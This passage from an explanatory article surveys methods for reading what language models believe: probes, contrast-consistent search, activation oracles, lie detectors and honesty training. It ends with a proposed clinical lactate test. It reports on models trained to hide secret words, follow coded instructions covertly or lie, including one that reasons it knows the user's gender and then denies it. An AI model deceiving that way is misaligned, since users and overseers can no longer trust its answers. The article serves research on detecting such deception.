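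Most of the probes tracked the truth rather than Bob's errors. The best type recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that tracks Bob's errors and one that tracks the truth. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Bob's own labels had an average AUROC of 0.53 for the correct answers, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The probe trained on Alice's easiest questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

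The models kept the truth available even when they didn't need it to give Bob's answers. On addition, a model has to compute the sum, because Bob adds one to its first digit. Bob judges film and product reviews by whether they contain any word from a list of positive words, which doesn't require understanding the review. The best type of probe still recovered 92% of the gap on reviews, compared with 81% on addition.

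Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. A developer who picked the layer that scored best on Alice's questions could therefore pick the wrong one. Two of the 12 sets were uninformative because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes about capital cities and authors.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a less ambitious approach, measuring how unusual each set of probe outputs was compared with those for Alice's easy questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A user could use this measure to tell when not to trust an answer, but not to find the right one.

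These results are encouraging, but the models had learned about the world from ordinary text before the researchers taught them to imitate Bob, so the extra training mostly had to teach them to switch between two ways of answering. A model trained from the start on hospital charts has had no training like Alice's questions, and might have learned only the equivalent of Bob's rule.

### Looking for truth without labels

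Every probe described so far needs some correct answers for training. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each question, CCS uses two versions of the text, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The researchers feed both into the network and record its activations. They subtract the average activation for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no". Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

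loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. On its own, it would let a probe answer 0.5 to everything. The right-hand term prevents this by rewarding the probe for making one of the two probabilities small. Here is the loss for a question about whether a patient has an infection.

| *p*⁺ ("yes") | *p*⁻ ("no") | Inconsistency | Lack of confidence | Loss |
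|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. CCS therefore divides statements into two groups without establishing which is the true one, and researchers need a few known answers to tell. Burns and colleagues found that CCS was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten sets of questions.

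Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in 2023 that many things besides truth are consistent in this way. Suppose a probe ignores the patient and detects whether a doctor wrote "infection" in the chart. It gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 if the word is there, and the reverse if it isn't. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe that detects any yes-or-no feature of the questions can also reach zero loss, although a simple probe may be unable to extract some features. In their experiments, CCS often found whichever feature was most prominent, such as an irrelevant word added to the text or the opinion of a character mentioned in it.

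On the quirky models, CCS also did worse when Mallen and colleagues included hard questions in its training data. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained only on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on everyone's questions, including Bob's. This is a weakness because the main attraction of a method that needs no labels is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer.

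More recent methods have the same difficulty. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on political statements that differ in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Performance also dropped on mathematics problems when the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions at random. Combining several probes, or adding some easy questions with known answers, helped only sometimes.

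In a model trained on hospital records, whether staff documented an infection might easily be more prominent than whether the patient has one, because documentation affects so many of the entries the model learns to predict.

### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe answers one question, whereas an *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer many questions about another model's activations. The oracle takes the activations directly into its network, in place of words, followed by a question in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, and the rest required the oracle to predict the text before or after the point where the activations came from.

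The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, the models were trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining activations. On a task where a model secretly followed coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

These scores are hard to interpret because an oracle might reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and answer from that text, without learning anything about what the model believed. This problem is called *text inversion*. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some of the tasks used to test such methods, a model given only the original text could do as well as one given the activations. In a hospital, such an oracle would act as a human simulator, reconstructing the chart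 and answering as a reader of the chart would.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a person's name. Nothing in the text revealed the person's favourite food, so the oracle had to get it from what the model had learned. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained version. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some of what the models had learned, but not reliably enough to trust a single answer.

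Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the method with training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about the second. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often made up details. On the secret-word task, the original oracle's individual answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when the question was repeated ten times and at least eight answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time. Such agreement occurred for only about a fifth of the questions, and it would not help if the oracle consistently reported the chart's contents instead of the model's belief.

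### Lie detectors and verified beliefs

A lie detector for language models is meant to flag statements the model believes to be false, so researchers need to know what the model believes to test one. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to say the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe it or has learned the phrase as a reflex. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and finds little evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly concealed.

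They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, to make the beliefs visible. One had learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to a bakery, it used the feminine form of the verb. It was also asked directly about the user's gender. It reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then said it had no information.

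The table shows the detectors' *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers they correctly identified. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie, with verified beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Three detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of follow-up answers | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| A language model that reads the written reasoning | Not in this comparison | 0.82 |

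In a comparison of 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, detection worked better on more capable models when the models were told to lie. This is less reassuring if the detectors stop working when a model learns to lie through training. The 0.82 is also inflated, because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose beliefs could be read from their reasoning. Researchers can verify that a model is lying only if they already have a way to detect the lie, so any such experiment leaves out lies that nobody can detect.

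### Training models to be more honest

Training can also change the model's answers. In their evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues labeled each example with the kind of evaluator behind the feedback, which reduced the model's agreement with wrong sums. As a control, they shuffled the labels so that these no longer matched the feedback. The model then accepted 47.6% of wrong answers, almost the same as with no labels, so the benefit came from the labels' content. With the correct labels, the model's answers also changed in the expected direction when the prompt described a stricter or more lenient evaluator.

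They also trained a model on political articles written from progressive or conservative viewpoints. When each article was labelled with its viewpoint and the final prompt asked for an unbiased article, another language model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training. The labels reduced the damage from the biased articles, but leaving those articles out would have been better.

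This method depends on developers knowing how their feedback goes wrong. They can label an article "strongly conservative" or an evaluator "easily persuaded". A hospital could label diagnoses by how thoroughly staff investigated, but it can't label an infection as missed if nobody knows it was.

Training models to be honest in general has had mixed results. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models whose developers had trained them to withhold or misstate information on sensitive subjects. Training one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to disclose hidden information made it somewhat better at recognising its own deceptive answers, but the same training did not help Qwen3-32B. Asking a censored model whether its previous answer was deceptive worked well without extra training. A direct question can be enough for these models because they know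 a great deal from text that others wrote freely, but it may not be enough for a model that learned the falsehood and the fact from the same record.

### When nobody can check the answer

Researchers can score a method only if they know the right answers, so none of these experiments directly measures performance on questions that nobody can check. They imitate that situation by hiding the answers from the method. The hardest quirky test is among the closest imitations, since the probes were trained without any hard questions or any examples of Bob's errors, and they still recovered most of the truth.

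*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the task was to pick the man's post from a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The researchers knew the answers from the blogs themselves, but human annotators were right only 60% of the time. On this task, the method drew out more of the model's ability than prompting it with examples the annotators had labelled. But it did no better than guessing when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference was not a concept the model already had.

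Success also depends on which unanswered questions the data contains. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on collections of computer commands in which 99% or all were safe, and on a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, where a good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. No method was reliable on either kind of problem. Hospitals would have both, because very few patients whom nobody suspects of having an infection actually have one, and some charts don't contain enough information to tell whether the patient has one.

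The evidence therefore supports using probes on a model that already represents the truth clearly, on questions similar to ones people can check. It doesn't support treating a probe's answer as the model's belief about an infection that left no trace anyone has learned to recognise. This fits Friedl and colleagues' proof that correct feedback on questions people can check can't guarantee honesty on questions they can't.

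### A proposed test for a clinical model

Hospitals have an advantage over most other settings because they can measure things that nobody would ordinarily measure. The following proposed test uses a model that predicts whole charts and can answer questions about them.

A hospital would measure lactate at 6 p.m. in 2,000 randomly chosen inpatients who consent, regardless of what their doctors suspect. Researchers would copy each chart just before the blood draw, leave out any sign of the study, and store the model's answers before the results arrived. Doctors could then see the results immediately and act on them without affecting the experiment.

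For each patient, the researchers would prepare three versions of the chart with identical vital signs, past results and notes. The first would have no pending order for a lactate test, the second would have an order from the patient's doctor, and the third would have an order that the ward places for every patient at 6 p.m. The researchers would edit only orders still waiting for results, because a chart with a result but no order would make no sense. They would also remove any notes that explain an order.

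The model would answer two questions about each version. The first, about the patient's state, is whether their lactate is above 2 millimoles per litre now. The second, about the record, is whether a lactate result above 2 will appear in the chart by midnight.

Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with similar charts, doctors order the test for 200, of whom 100 have high lactate. Of the 800 untested patients, 40 also have high lactate, and tests later that evening would detect eight of those 40. The best answers would then be as follows.

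| Version of the chart | Lactate is high now | High result will appear by midnight |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 5% | 1% |
| Order from the patient's doctor | 50% | 50% |
| Order placed for every patient | 14% | 14% |

A doctor's order should change the model's answer about the patient's state much more than an order placed for everyone does. A model that answered 50% in both cases would be treating any order as a sign of concern. A model that answered 1% to both questions when there was no order would be reporting the record instead of the patient's state.

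The proportions alone wouldn't settle the matter, since a model could multiply its predictions of the record by five and get the right average. The researchers should also take the patients whose doctors had actually ordered no test, and measure how well each of the model's answers ranked those with high lactate above the rest. At the rates in the example, 2,000 patients would include 1,600 untested ones, about 80 of whom would have high lactate. If the answer about the state ranked the untested patients no better than the prediction of the record did, there would be no sign that the model was reporting anything more than that prediction.

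The researchers could then train a probe on the patients whose doctors had ordered tests and apply it to the others, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice and Bob. If the probe ranked the untested patients better than the model's own answers did, the model might contain information that its answers didn't reflect. But the probe could also be estimating lactate from the pulse and temperature. To check, the researchers would train an equally simple classifier directly on the chart. They would also alter the quantity that the probe had found and see whether this changed the model's predictions of future lactate results on a ward that tests everyone.

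Lactate suits this test because one blood sample comes close to measuring the patient's actual state. Infection would be harder to use because skin bacteria can contaminate a culture, so many of the positive cultures among patients nobody suspects of being infected could be false. Researchers would need repeated samples and later follow-up to decide which patients had been infected, and some cases would probably remain uncertain.
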